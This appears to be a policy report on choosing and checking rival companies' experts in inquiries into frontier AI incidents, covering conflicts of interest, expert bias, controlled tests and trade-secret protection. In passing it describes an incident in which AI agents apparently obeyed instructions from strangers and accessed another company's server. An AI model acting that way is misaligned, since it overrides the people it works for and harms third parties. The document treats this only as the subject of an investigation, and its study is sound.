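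The replacement deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft in some products and gave evidence to the review. He had since left to run a think tank, and the report lists only that affiliation. Under the Board's rules, DHS lawyers would have reviewed his finances, and there is no public sign that the old tie affected his judgement. But readers of the report cannot tell what the lawyers considered. A body investigating AI incidents could publish each participant's relevant ties and the reason for every recusal without revealing the value of anyone's shares.

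Government members can have conflicts too. President Biden had ordered the Board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers reached federal agencies through an American software supplier. DHS instead assigned it a flaw in the widely used Log4j software. Silvers told ProPublica that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, suspected that DHS had avoided the subject because a review would have had to document serious government negligence. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had long known about a flaw the SolarWinds hackers used, and critics argued that a review might have exposed the company's weak security before the 2023 breach. DHS disputed this. GAO at first found that the Board had failed to carry out Biden's order, but after DHS objected, GAO accepted other government reviews as a substitute.

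An AI inquiry could face a similar problem if the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the model before release and missed the danger. Its staff would be judging their own work if they sat on the panel. The people who ran those tests should appear as witnesses instead.

The Board also had no full-time staff, dedicated budget or subpoena power. Tarah Wheeler, a security executive who had co-written a plan for a body more like the NTSB, is quoted by ProPublica as saying that DHS had adopted none of the plan's recommendations. Silvers replied that a new agency with its own professionals would be extremely expensive, take many years to build and draw scarce specialists away from the rest of government. But without permanent investigators, the Board depended heavily on people with other jobs, which made conflicts of interest more common.

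Conflicts can also arise after a review. The Washington Times (2024) pointed out that cybersecurity specialists often move between government and industry, which makes it hard to remove every conflict. Federal law bars officials, including part-time advisers like the Board's private members, from working on a matter that would affect the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job. It also limits their ability to represent a new employer before the government on the same matter. Neither restriction stops them from joining the company they reviewed, or one of its competitors, once the report is out. An AI investigator could ask experts who judge an incident to wait six months or a year before taking such a job. A much longer ban would discourage the experts the inquiry needs from taking part.

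### The Board's dismissal and possible successors

On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The official reason was to end the misuse of resources, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board's fourth review, of Chinese hacking of American telecoms networks, ended unfinished.

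The Board's seats were still empty in November 2026. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes failures that month at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency, and how the organisations were largely left to investigate them on their own. But Lawfare noted that the administration had kept the executive order that created the Board, so DHS could still appoint new members.

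The dismissals matter to anyone choosing experts, even though DHS did not give conflicts of interest as its reason for them, because an expert whom officials can remove at any time has a reason to avoid conclusions those officials dislike. Appointing experts for the whole inquiry, and removing them only for misconduct or a newly discovered conflict of interest, would give them some protection.

Congress is considering two possible successors, both covering AI. In November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. The board would have rules on membership and conflicts of interest but no power to regulate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Senator Ed Markey's September bill would instead create an independent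 five-member board with subpoena power, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The European rule

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves less to case-by-case judgement. Article 68 creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must declare their interests publicly. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and they must meet the same conditions even if they are not on the panel. A current Anthropic engineer therefore could not evaluate an OpenAI model for the Commission, even for a narrow task.

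A rule that excludes competitors' staff is simple to apply to current employees, and it leaves the affected developer no competitor on the investigation to object to. It also keeps evaluation records away from people who will return to a competing laboratory. However, the Commission cannot then appoint the people with the most recent experience of training frontier models.

The rule can also exclude people with little stake in the result. The Act's definition of a provider includes any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system could count. On a strict reading, a similar rule might have kept the bank's representative off the Microsoft review. Former employees are a harder case because the Act sets no waiting period after someone leaves a provider. The Commission has to settle this in its detailed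 rules and its choice of experts.

The American rule is more flexible, because a Google executive can help with reviews that don't concern Google or its competitors. In a frontier AI inquiry, however, the two rules would exclude many of the same people from judging. The Cyber Safety Review Board could lose several members and still find specialists at a bank or a telecoms company. But recusal in a frontier AI inquiry would remove most people with current experience of training frontier models, because they work for the affected developer or one of its competitors.

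The American approach would let an investigator appoint a rival's engineer to advise on one technical question without deciding the findings. The EU's rule does not allow this for an evaluation, though neither article forbids the Commission from asking rival companies for information, as the Board did. A sensible combination is to hold everyone who decides the findings to the EU's standard, and to let competitors' staff who don't meet it give evidence, as the Board did.

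### Current staff, staff on leave and former staff

Employees of frontier developers could also take leave to join an inquiry, or join one after resigning. Either way, they would be somewhat more independent, but their knowledge would be somewhat less current.

| | Current staff of a rival | Staff on leave from a rival | Former staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Up to date | Up to date at first | Ages quickly |
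| Financial ties | Salary and usually shares | Usually shares and a job to return to | Sometimes shares |
| Who limits what they can say | Employer | Employer | Former employer, through confidentiality duties |
| Risk to the affected developer's secrets | Immediate | When the leave ends | If they join another developer |
| Most suitable role | Answering specific questions | Technical work under the investigator's direction | Advising, or judging if free of other ties |

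Staff on leave can appear more independent than they are. Someone who expects to return to Google in six months has nearly the same reason to please Google as someone still working there. Leave makes them more independent if the government pays their salary and the company stops adding to their shares and promises in writing not to penalise them for the findings. After returning, they should avoid related commercial work for a period, as members of a clean team do.

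Such terms would put some people off, and the government already struggles to match private pay. A bill introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act would set up a trial programme at CISA to recruit AI specialists from companies, universities and research institutes. These recruits could become useful investigators, but they would need the same screening as anyone else.

Former staff are the best candidates for judging if they left at least a year ago and kept no shares. Shares in a privately owned company can be hard to sell, and putting them in a trust does little good if the owner knows what the trust holds. Former staff who cannot sell their shares can advise instead of judging.

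The investigator can keep the inquiry's knowledge current by asking rival companies for written answers on recent training methods and having the former employees assess them. The former employees may spot an evasive answer that a government official would miss. If they disagree with a rival's account, the investigator can ask a second rival the same question before relying on either.

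## Detecting and correcting exaggeration

Screening keeps out the experts with the most to gain, but the investigator still has to decide how much to trust the rest. A rival's engineer may have reason to overstate a fault or play it down. Because motives are hard to prove, it is more practical to check the analysis for distortion and to ask for help in ways that make distortion harder.

### How a rival's interest affects the analysis

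Distortion can begin when an expert suggests possible causes. After the Hugging Face attack, an engineer whose company trains agents differently from OpenAI might have suspected OpenAI's training first. An engineer whose company uses similar training might have started with the design of the test. Both suggestions would be reasonable, but they would send investigators to different records. An investigator who hears only one may not notice that the other possibility was left out.

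Severity ratings leave even more room for bias, because "severe" has no fixed meaning. Suppose an agent copies files from another company's server. One expert could stress that the agent got in, and another that the files were already public. The investigator can reduce this disagreement by asking for specific facts instead of a rating, such as how many systems the agent reached, how long staff took to notice and whether they could have stopped it.

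A rival's expert may also say, "We would not have done this." This implies that the rival has a rule against the practice, that its staff follow the rule, and that following it would have prevented the incident. Records can confirm that the rule exists and that staff follow it, and a test may show whether it would have helped. But nobody can easily check whether the rival would have kept to its rule under the same pressure and without knowing the outcome.

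Leniency is harder to spot because it often involves leaving criticism out. An expert whose employer has the same weakness may describe it as a known limitation of the technology. Another may omit a criticism because the affected developer's engineers could be examining that expert's company next year. The investigator can test for leniency by asking which of the conditions behind the incident also exist at the expert's company.

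### What BP's competitors said about its well

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. BP's competitors then testified about its decisions, tested its cement and helped it try to stop the leak, so the case lets us compare three ways to use rivals.

On 15 June, with oil still flowing, the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell's American business appeared beside BP's American head at a congressional hearing. According to the transcript, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (House Subcommittee on Energy and Environment, 2010), Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil said his company would have used a different well design and a different cement, and would have tested the cement before removing the heavy fluid that held back the pressure. John Watson of Chevron objected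 to BP's choice of a single string of steel pipe running from the top of the well to the bottom. Marvin Odum of Shell said his company would not have drilled a well with that mechanical setup.

They already knew the outcome and had seen a list of BP's suspected mistakes, which two committee chairmen had sent to BP the day before. Joe Barton, the senior Republican on the full committee, compared the exchange to a radio phone-in on the Monday after a football defeat, when every caller knows what the coach should have done.

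Besides their rivalry with BP, the executives had a shared commercial reason to present the company as an exception. President Obama had halted deepwater drilling, and Tillerson put the cost of a typical deepwater operation at about $1 million a day. If the accident came from BP's own choices, the government had less reason to keep everyone else's rigs idle.

The other four companies' spill plans made them look much more like BP. The same consultancy had written all five companies' plans, and Ed Markey, the subcommittee's chairman, said they were 90% identical. ExxonMobil's instructions for an uncontrolled blowout matched BP's almost word for word. Four of the plans discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Three gave a telephone number for the same expert, who had died in 2005.

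The spill plans showed that a confident assurance from one of these companies was not enough. They did not disprove what the executives had said about the well, because a company can drill carefully and still plan badly for a spill. According to Courthouse News, Tillerson conceded that the industry was "not well equipped" for major spills. That admission deserves more weight than his account of how ExxonMobil would have drilled, because it hurt his own company.

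The testimony about drilling was still useful because it was specific enough to check. Tillerson said ExxonMobil had drilled 35 deepwater wells in the Gulf in ten years. An investigator could have asked for their designs and counted how many followed the practice he described. Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, said BP's own plan review had recommended against the single string of pipe because it would leave only one barrier to gas if the cement failed. The reviewers had no competitor to damage and did not yet know that the well would blow out.

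### Chevron's cement tests

The presidential commission investigating the Macondo well accident asked Chevron for measurements instead of a judgement. Halliburton had supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The cement contained nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter, and if the bubbles do not stay evenly spread, such cement can set badly and let oil and gas through. The commission's lawyers obtained the recipe from Halliburton and had Chevron test it. Halliburton agreed that Chevron's laboratory was highly qualified, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tests suggest Macondo cement was unstable, commission told*.

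Chevron's staff worked from Halliburton's laboratory report, written eight days before the explosion. The industry's test standards leave laboratories some choices, such as how to heat and stir the cement before adding gas, and Halliburton declined to explain which choices it had made. Chevron's staff therefore ran nine foam tests under varying conditions, none of which produced a stable foam (Chevron, *Cement Testing Results*, 2010).

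Chevron also repeated some of Halliburton's other measurements, and many of the results were similar. Both laboratories recorded the same density for the cement before foaming. In matching tests, the cement took a little over seven and a half hours to thicken at Halliburton and about eight and a quarter at Chevron. This agreement makes it less likely that Chevron mixed the cement badly or set out to discredit Halliburton.

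The materials Halliburton sent Chevron for testing represented those used on the rig, but none came from the rig itself. The commission's lawyers acknowledged that a laboratory could not perfectly reproduce conditions in the well, but they still thought the results strongly suggested that the cement had been unstable, which may have contributed to the blowout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tests before Deepwater Horizon explosion showed faulty cement, panel says* (2010). Halliburton objected that its tests differed significantly from the commission's. But the Lawrence Journal-World's *Tests warned of cement troubles before BP oil well blowout in Gulf* reports that Halliburton's own February test of a slightly different mixture had also indicated that the cement could fail.

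Chevron had an interest in the result, because bad cement in one well threatens the rest of the industry less than a general danger in deep water would. But its report set out its procedures and measurements, so Halliburton or BP could have challenged it by repeating any of the nine tests. Nobody could check Tillerson's testimony this way. The commission's lawyers decided for themselves what the results meant, so Chevron did not have to judge BP.

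### Help with stopping the leak

Competitors also helped BP during the emergency. Chevron said it had sent experts to assist BP and to advise the Coast Guard on marine transport, and Shell said it had provided experts, equipment and a training centre for use as a headquarters. Lamar McKay, the head of BP America, confirmed that all the companies at the hearing were helping to stop the leak.

Bias was less of a problem in the effort to stop BP's oil spill, because every company wanted the oil to stop and engineers could see on camera whether it had. The weakness was that the companies lacked knowledge. According to Waxman, Shell planned to respond to a blowout with the same methods that had already failed on BP's well. A rival's help in an emergency may be valuable, but investigators learn little from it about what caused the accident. If an AI system were still causing harm, an investigator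 could welcome a competitor's help in stopping it and ask someone else to explain how the harm began.

### The allegiance experiment

Oil executives openly speak for their companies, but experts who try to be impartial can also favour one side, often without realising it. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who believed they were doing paid work on real cases.

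The researchers first trained the experts to use two standard tools for assessing sex offenders. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits, and scoring it requires considerable judgement. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending and is more standardised. About three weeks later, the experts returned to score case files for $400. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half the defence. All then scored the same main files. Only four guessed that the job was not real, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

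On each of the three main files, the prosecution's experts scored the offender about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did on the 40-point PCL-R. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary variation would produce less than 3% of the time.

Researchers often express such a gap as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives a range of 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R. At 0.85, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% without bias. For the Static-99R, the range was 0.14 to 0.42,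 and the differences were not statistically significant.

Not every expert showed bias, as Murrie notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to bias, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An expert's sincere assurance of fairness is therefore weak evidence that the expert is unbiased.

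The study had no group hired by a neutral party, so it measures how far apart the two sides were but not which was further from the truth. Its experts were also psychologists, and a rival's engineer advising a public inquiry would not be working for either side in court. But these experts had known their supposed client for only 15 minutes, and an engineer with years of loyalty to a rival company, and shares in it, might be more biased.

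The smaller effect on the more standardised tool suggests that investigators should ask narrow, factual questions. Asking people to be fair has worked less well. Short reminded some participants of an expert witness's duty to be impartial and found no improvement, though that experiment had only 38 participants and could have missed a modest effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people trained in judging witness credibility to assess a case on behalf of the defence, the prosecution's side or the court. Half had to weigh each piece of evidence against every explanation in a grid. Who had hired them did not significantly affect their overall ratings, but it did affect which evidence they emphasised, and the grid did not correct this.

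Bias can also affect who agrees to help. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Engineers who already distrust OpenAI may likewise be more willing to investigate it. The investigator should pick from a list of qualified people instead of accepting whoever comes forward.

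### What a biased opinion is worth

A biased opinion can still be informative if the investigator knows which way the bias runs. Suppose experience suggests a 30% chance that a certain kind of fault is severe, and a neutral expert calls a fault severe 90% of the time when it is severe and 10% of the time when it is not. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any expert.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 such faults are severe. The neutral expert calls 270 of those severe, along with 70 of the other 700. Of the 340 faults the expert calls severe, 270 really are, or 79%. A rival who exaggerates calls 95% of the severe faults severe, but also 50% of the others. That gives 285 correct "severe" ratings and 350 false ones, so a "severe" rating from the rival raises the chance that a fault is severe only from 30% to 45%.

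When the same rival says a fault is not severe, its judgment is strong evidence because it is eager to find problems. It says this about only 15 of the severe faults and 350 of the others, so the chance that the fault is severe falls to 4%.

The result changes if the rival wants to protect the industry. Suppose its expert says "severe" for only 50% of severe faults and 5% of other faults. Hearing "severe" then raises the chance that the fault is severe to 81%, but hearing "not severe" lowers it only to 18%.

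| Expert | Says "severe" when it is | Says "severe" when it is not | Chance it is severe after "severe" | Chance it is severe after "not severe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Rival who exaggerates | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Rival who protects the industry | 50% | 5% | 81% | 18% |
| Rival with either motive, equally likely | 72.5% | 27.5% | 53% | 14% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because an investigator often cannot tell which motive is stronger. Either answer is then less informative than a neutral expert's would be. Guessing the motive wrongly is also dangerous. An investigator who mistakes a protective rival for an exaggerating one would hear "not severe" and put the chance that the incident was severe at 4% when it is really 18%.

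### Blind questions and known answers

A blind question removes the motive to harm a particular competitor if the expert cannot tell whose case it is. The investigator leaves out names, changes details that do not affect the answer, and mixes the real case with others. Afterwards, the expert guesses where each case came from. The field is so small that experts will often guess correctly, and the investigator should then treat the answer as if the expert had known the source from the start.

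Disguising a case can remove details an expert needs to solve it. It also does little about an expert who wants to protect the whole industry, because they may be just as lenient towards an unnamed developer.

Investigators can measure an expert's bias in either direction by mixing the unsolved case with known-answer controls, which are cases whose severity they have already established. Harmless controls are needed to catch exaggeration, and severe ones to catch leniency. In the invented example, the neutral expert and the exaggerating rival call severe faults severe at similar rates, 90% and 95%, but they call other faults severe 10% and 50% of the time.

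A few harmless control cases can distinguish a heavily biased expert from a neutral one, but they cannot measure the bias precisely enough to calculate a reliable correction. If a rival's expert calls five out of ten such cases severe, the expert's true rate of calling harmless cases severe could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

Some of the control cases should come from the rival's own past. For example, an Anthropic engineer could rate both Anthropic's disclosed break-ins during security tests and a similar incident at another company. The engineer would probably recognise Anthropic's cases, so it may be better to do this openly, using the same written scale and giving a reason for every difference in the ratings. Showing the ratings together makes a double standard harder to defend.

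The main difficulty is finding enough control cases. Few AI incidents have had a thorough public investigation, and the accepted account of an incident may come from the company responsible for it. Experts who suspect that some cases are controls may also be more careful than usual, which does no harm if they are equally careful with the real case.

### Separate answers and written predictions

Asking two companies the same question helps if they answer separately, so each should submit its answer and reasons in writing before learning what the other said. In the invented example, a "severe" rating from one rival that exaggerates raises the chance that the incident is severe from 30% to 45%. If a second rival with the same bias independently agrees, the chance rises to 61%. If the second is only repeating the first, or always makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 45%.

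Five large oil companies appeared to agree about how to handle a blowout, but one consultancy had written all five of their spill plans. AI engineers move between companies and read the same research, so experts from several companies may also agree without being independent sources. Where possible, the investigator should choose companies with different interests, such as one that uses the suspect method and one that does not, and compare the reasons each gives. When the companies disagree, their disagreement often shows which records to demand next.

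Written predictions prevent an expert from reinterpreting a result after seeing it. Before a test, the expert states which results would support their explanation and which would count against it. Suppose a rival's engineer thinks OpenAI's agents obeyed strangers because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. The engineer could predict that a version of the model saved before that training would obey strangers much less often. If both versions obeyed equally often, that would be evidence against the explanation.

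A rival that claims its own agents would never have behaved this way could also write down how often it expects them to do so in a similar test, and then run the test under the investigator's supervision.

A prediction is of little use if it is vague or if several explanations would lead to the same result. An expert can also propose a test that the affected developer is certain to fail, so before approving a test, the investigator should ask other people what its result would mean. Sometimes investigators can't get access to the model a test requires, as happened to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

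### Tests in place of opinions

Chevron's work for the commission is a good model for using a rival's laboratory. The investigator chose the question, the company under suspicion supplied the materials, and Chevron varied the test conditions where the original method was unclear. An AI inquiry could also have someone else repeat the test. The affected developer should get a chance to object to the method before the test, while there is still time to improve it.

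AI tests need more repetition than cement tests, because a model may behave differently each time. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, ten runs have about a 60% chance of showing no misbehavior. A rival that wanted to clear the technology could stop after ten runs, while one that wanted to condemn it could keep testing until the agent misbehaved and report only that run. The investigator should therefore set the number of runs in advance and require the rival to report every result.

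A repeatable test can still mislead if its conditions are unrealistic. For example, the thermal test in the Flight 427 inquiry revealed a real weakness but did not prove what caused the crash. A test also cannot establish whether a company was careless, because that depends on what the company knew and what precautions were reasonable.

### When every rival has the same bias

All these methods are weaker when the rivals share an interest or an assumption. If every frontier developer trains agents in roughly the same way, their experts may all call the resulting fault normal. Two companies answering separately would then agree, and a blind question would get the same reply. Testing would not help either if nobody thought to propose the right test.

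The investigator then needs someone from outside the group. An academic or a security specialist has less reason to regard the industry's habits as normal. The organisation that suffered the harm, such as Hugging Face, can describe consequences that developers might overlook. Former employees can explain which problems their old companies treated as routine.

The investigator can also use records to test a belief that companies share. If several companies call a type of failure rare, the investigator can ask each of them how many times it has happened, how they searched for it and how many runs they examined, because a company that has never looked for the failure cannot know that it is rare.

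Before publishing, the investigator should rewrite the main findings using only records and tests that others can check, leaving out rivals' opinions. Any finding that can't be supported this way depends on a competitor's judgement. The investigator should either find other support for it or tell readers whose opinion it rests on and what that person's employer stood to gain.

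## Protecting trade secrets on both sides

To check a rival expert's opinion against the incident records, people must be able to see those records, which contain much of what a frontier developer keeps from its competitors. The rival's secrets are also at risk, because its engineers can hardly explain a competitor's failure without drawing on what they learned at work.

### What an incident file contains

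The investigator should sort the file by type of material before a rival's expert sees any of it. The expert often does not need the materials that are most valuable to a competitor.

| Material | What a rival could gain | What an expert can usually work from |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | A working copy of the model | Results of tests that the investigator runs |
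| Architecture, the model's internal design | Ideas for its own next model | A general description, if anything |
| Training recipe, meaning the data, the rewards and their order | Methods that took costly experiments to find | Details of the one stage under suspicion |
| Training environments, the simulated tasks in which agents practise | Ready-made exercises for its own agents | A rebuilt version of the relevant task |
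| System instructions, the standing text that tells a model how to behave | Product design and safeguards | The passage that bears on the failure |
| Unreleased capabilities | Warning of a competitor's next product | Usually nothing |
| Customer data | Customers' names, uses and private files | Invented data in the same format |
| Raw reasoning transcripts | Material for training its own models | Excerpts that the investigator picks |

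The transcripts are the hardest to protect because an inquiry needs them most. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on that text. But developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's output, and written reasoning is especially useful for this because it includes the steps as well as the answer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning from users.

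Limiting how much of the transcripts rival experts see helps protect trade secrets. The full set of Hugging Face transcripts would give them a large sample of an unreleased model's work. A few dozen short excerpts would be nearly useless for training but might still let an expert judge how an agent reasoned, provided the investigator, not the affected developer, chose them.

Details that look harmless on their own, such as the number of agents, the times of their actions and the length of their transcripts, could together help a competitor estimate how much computing power the developer uses for a training run. The file may also contain the victim's secrets, such as passwords or weaknesses in its defences, so the investigator needs the victim's agreement as well before sharing those parts.

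### What a rival gives away

A rival company's experts can reveal its secrets through the questions they ask. Suppose a Google engineer asks whether OpenAI's agents began cooperating before or after a particular change to their rewards. OpenAI's staff would learn that Google has some reason to think the timing matters. If the engineer asks for a measurement that OpenAI never recorded, OpenAI may start recording it.

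Tests reveal more of a rival's trade secrets than questions do, because a good test contains the rival's method for detecting a problem. The affected developer could copy the method, or train its next model to pass that test without fixing the underlying fault.

The investigator can reduce this reverse leak by rewording the rival's questions and asking them alongside its own, so that the affected developer cannot tell which came from the rival. Each round of questions then takes longer, and the investigator may lose a technical distinction in the rewording. Tests are harder to disguise, because the affected developer needs to see a test's method in order to challenge it. If the rival will not let the developer see the method, the investigator can use the result as a lead but should not base a finding on it.

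### Why a promise of silence is not enough

Experts bound by a confidentiality agreement still remember what they learned. An engineer who has read that a competitor's experiment failed will probably not propose the same experiment at their own company, and may not notice the influence.

American courts have faced this problem when employees change jobs. William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager who knew the company's pricing and marketing plans, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold the competing drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, but in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995) a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order keeping him out of the new job for several months. The court reasoned that he could not make decisions about Quaker's drinks without relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans, an argument lawyers call inevitable disclosure. Redmond's lack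 of candour about his move also influenced the judges, so the case does not show that courts would restrain every honest employee.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, rejects the inevitable disclosure argument altogether. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the trade secret law firm Beck Reed Riden, traces the rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The court reasoned that inevitable disclosure would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on working for competitors, which California does not permit. Neither possessing a trade secret nor being likely to use it is unlawful there, so an affected developer would have to show that the rival actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means.

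### The lawsuits over departing staff

The main test so far of these rules between frontier developers is xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI. Eight engineers and executives left xAI, now SpaceXAI, for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of taking source code and other confidential material, and sued OpenAI for allegedly encouraging it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim in February 2026 because xAI had described the employees' conduct before they joined OpenAI but not OpenAI's own conduct.

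xAI tried again, relying mainly on a recruiting presentation in which Li allegedly revealed how xAI had trained its model Grok 4. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and did not allow another. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that even if Li had revealed secrets, xAI claimed only that OpenAI received them, and the judge held that a company must do something active to "acquire" a secret unlawfully. xAI gave notice in July that it would appeal, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on as Apple secrets fight revs up*, so the dismissal may not be final. On 30 September the judge refused OpenAI's request for about $1 million in legal fees, because xAI's allegations had fallen short without being "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports.

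An inquiry interview resembles that recruiting presentation because in both, an engineer explains past work to people from a competitor. On Lin's reasoning, a rival's expert who volunteers their employer's methods takes a personal legal risk, while the affected developer's staff who listen may have done nothing wrong unless they use what they heard.

Proving use would be hard, however. Beck Reed Riden point out that a frontier model's code runs to millions of lines and that even its makers cannot fully explain how it works, so a competitor could rarely trace a stolen idea to a particular ability. Courts sometimes infer use from the speed of development. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company persuaded a court that a new competitor could not have developed its abilities independently in the ten weeks since a former executive had left. AI companies release new abilities so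 often that a sudden improvement is weaker evidence of use.

The same inference could hurt an innocent rival. If the rival's engineer read OpenAI's records in March and the rival released a much better agent in June, OpenAI might suspect theft. Before the engineer sees anything, the rival should write a dated description of its own related work and leave it, sealed, with someone both companies trust.

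Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns planned consumer devices rather than AI models, but it shows what a court can do. Apple alleges that a former engineer downloaded Apple files while working for OpenAI and that OpenAI's interviewers asked recruits to bring Apple parts. OpenAI denies wanting Apple's secrets. At a hearing on 14 October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple, and OpenAI promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, the court can enforce the promise, and OpenAI must also collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The judge called a wider search, covering every device and file store that held Apple's secrets, a "huge ask". The trial is set for July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off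 over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation in return. It said that someone who had left Apple for OpenAI and then returned had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

A rival expert returns to their own employer after seeing a competitor's confidential information. An investigator should therefore have both the expert and the employer sign the confidentiality terms, and should list in advance the few devices the expert may use for the inquiry. If a dispute arises, those devices can be checked, whereas a court would probably refuse to order a search of the whole company.

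### Who should not see the file

Companies that sue each other must hand over confidential evidence, so courts often have to decide who may read a competitor's secrets. In *U.S. Steel v. United States* (1984), a federal appeals court held that a judge could not exclude lawyers simply because they worked for one of the companies. The judge should ask whether a particular lawyer takes part in competitive decision-making, which means advising on or helping to make decisions about matters such as pricing and product design in light of information about a competitor.

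In *Brown Bag v. Symantec* (1992), a software company wanted its in-house lawyer to see a competitor's trade secrets. The appeals court weighed the risk of accidental disclosure against the harm to the company's ability to argue its case. It did not suggest that the lawyer was dishonest, but his job included advising the company on contracts, marketing and employment, so he would have had to withhold advice from his employer or risk revealing the secrets by accident. The court upheld an order that kept the material from him but let an independent consultant examine it.

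These decisions do not bind someone investigating an AI incident, but the test is useful because it depends on a person's work, not a judgement of their character. It is also stricter for engineers than it first appears, because product design counts. An engineer who chooses how to train a rival's next agent fails the test even if they have never seen a price list. A researcher who tests released models for dangerous behaviour might pass, unless those tests help decide when the company releases a model. Because job titles reveal little about this, the investigator should ask candidates which decisions they influenced and which planning meetings they attended in the past six months.

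The court also considers harm to the case, but this matters little if a former employee or an independent evaluator could answer the question almost as well.

### Limiting what the expert learns

Asking an expert a question without naming the developer reveals the least, though the wording can still leak a secret. An expert who is asked "Does rewarding agents for replying to each other make them obey strangers?" can infer that some developer probably uses such rewards. The investigator can instead ask about the symptom, or list several possible causes, including some that do not apply. An expert could reply within a day or two, though only in general terms.

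If the expert needs something to examine, the investigator can send a small sample of the records or rebuild the test setting with invented names and data. Chevron's cement tests for the oil spill commission worked this way. Rebuilding a simple AI test might take days, and a complicated one might take weeks. If the failure does not recur in the copy, the investigator cannot tell whether the copy lacks something important or the original model's training caused the failure. Paraphrasing transcripts makes them less useful for training other models, but can also remove clues.

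On-site reading lets the expert see the original records without keeping any. The expert works in a secure room with no phone or internet connection, and the investigator checks any notes before the expert takes them out, though the expert will still remember some of what they read. The investigator should provide the room and the computers, because a developer that hosts the visit could see which files the expert opens and what words they search for. This method is more accurate than using a sample, but it is slow, and the expert will need software inside the room to search records of this size. The investigator should log every passage the expert relies on so that someone else can check it.

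Experts remember what they see, so a clean team's terms restrict what they can do afterwards. Each member and their employer sign these terms, and the member reports to the investigator instead of their usual manager. When the work ends, the employer keeps the member off related projects until the information has lost most of its value. Six to twelve months is a reasonable starting point for training methods, which change quickly, but a long-term product plan might need more. Members can study the relevant training records in detail, which makes a clean team the most accurate way to use a rival's staff on questions about training. But they cannot ask colleagues outside the team for help, so the team has to include all the specialists it needs.

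The companies' lawyers could spend weeks on the terms of a clean team unless an industry body has settled them beforehand, and the rival loses an engineer's normal work for months. Some of the best candidates will refuse. California also voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, even those signed in another state, as Mondaq notes. An employer can still assign its own engineer to other work. But if the engineer resigns and joins a third developer, a promise to avoid similar work there may be unenforceable, leaving only the engineer's duty of confidence.

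When material is too sensitive for any competitor to see, a neutral reviewer can study both companies' records and give each only the conclusion. The rival's engineers would explain what to look for. The reviewer might then report that both companies trained agents to collaborate but only one limited whose instructions the agents would accept, without revealing how either company did its training.

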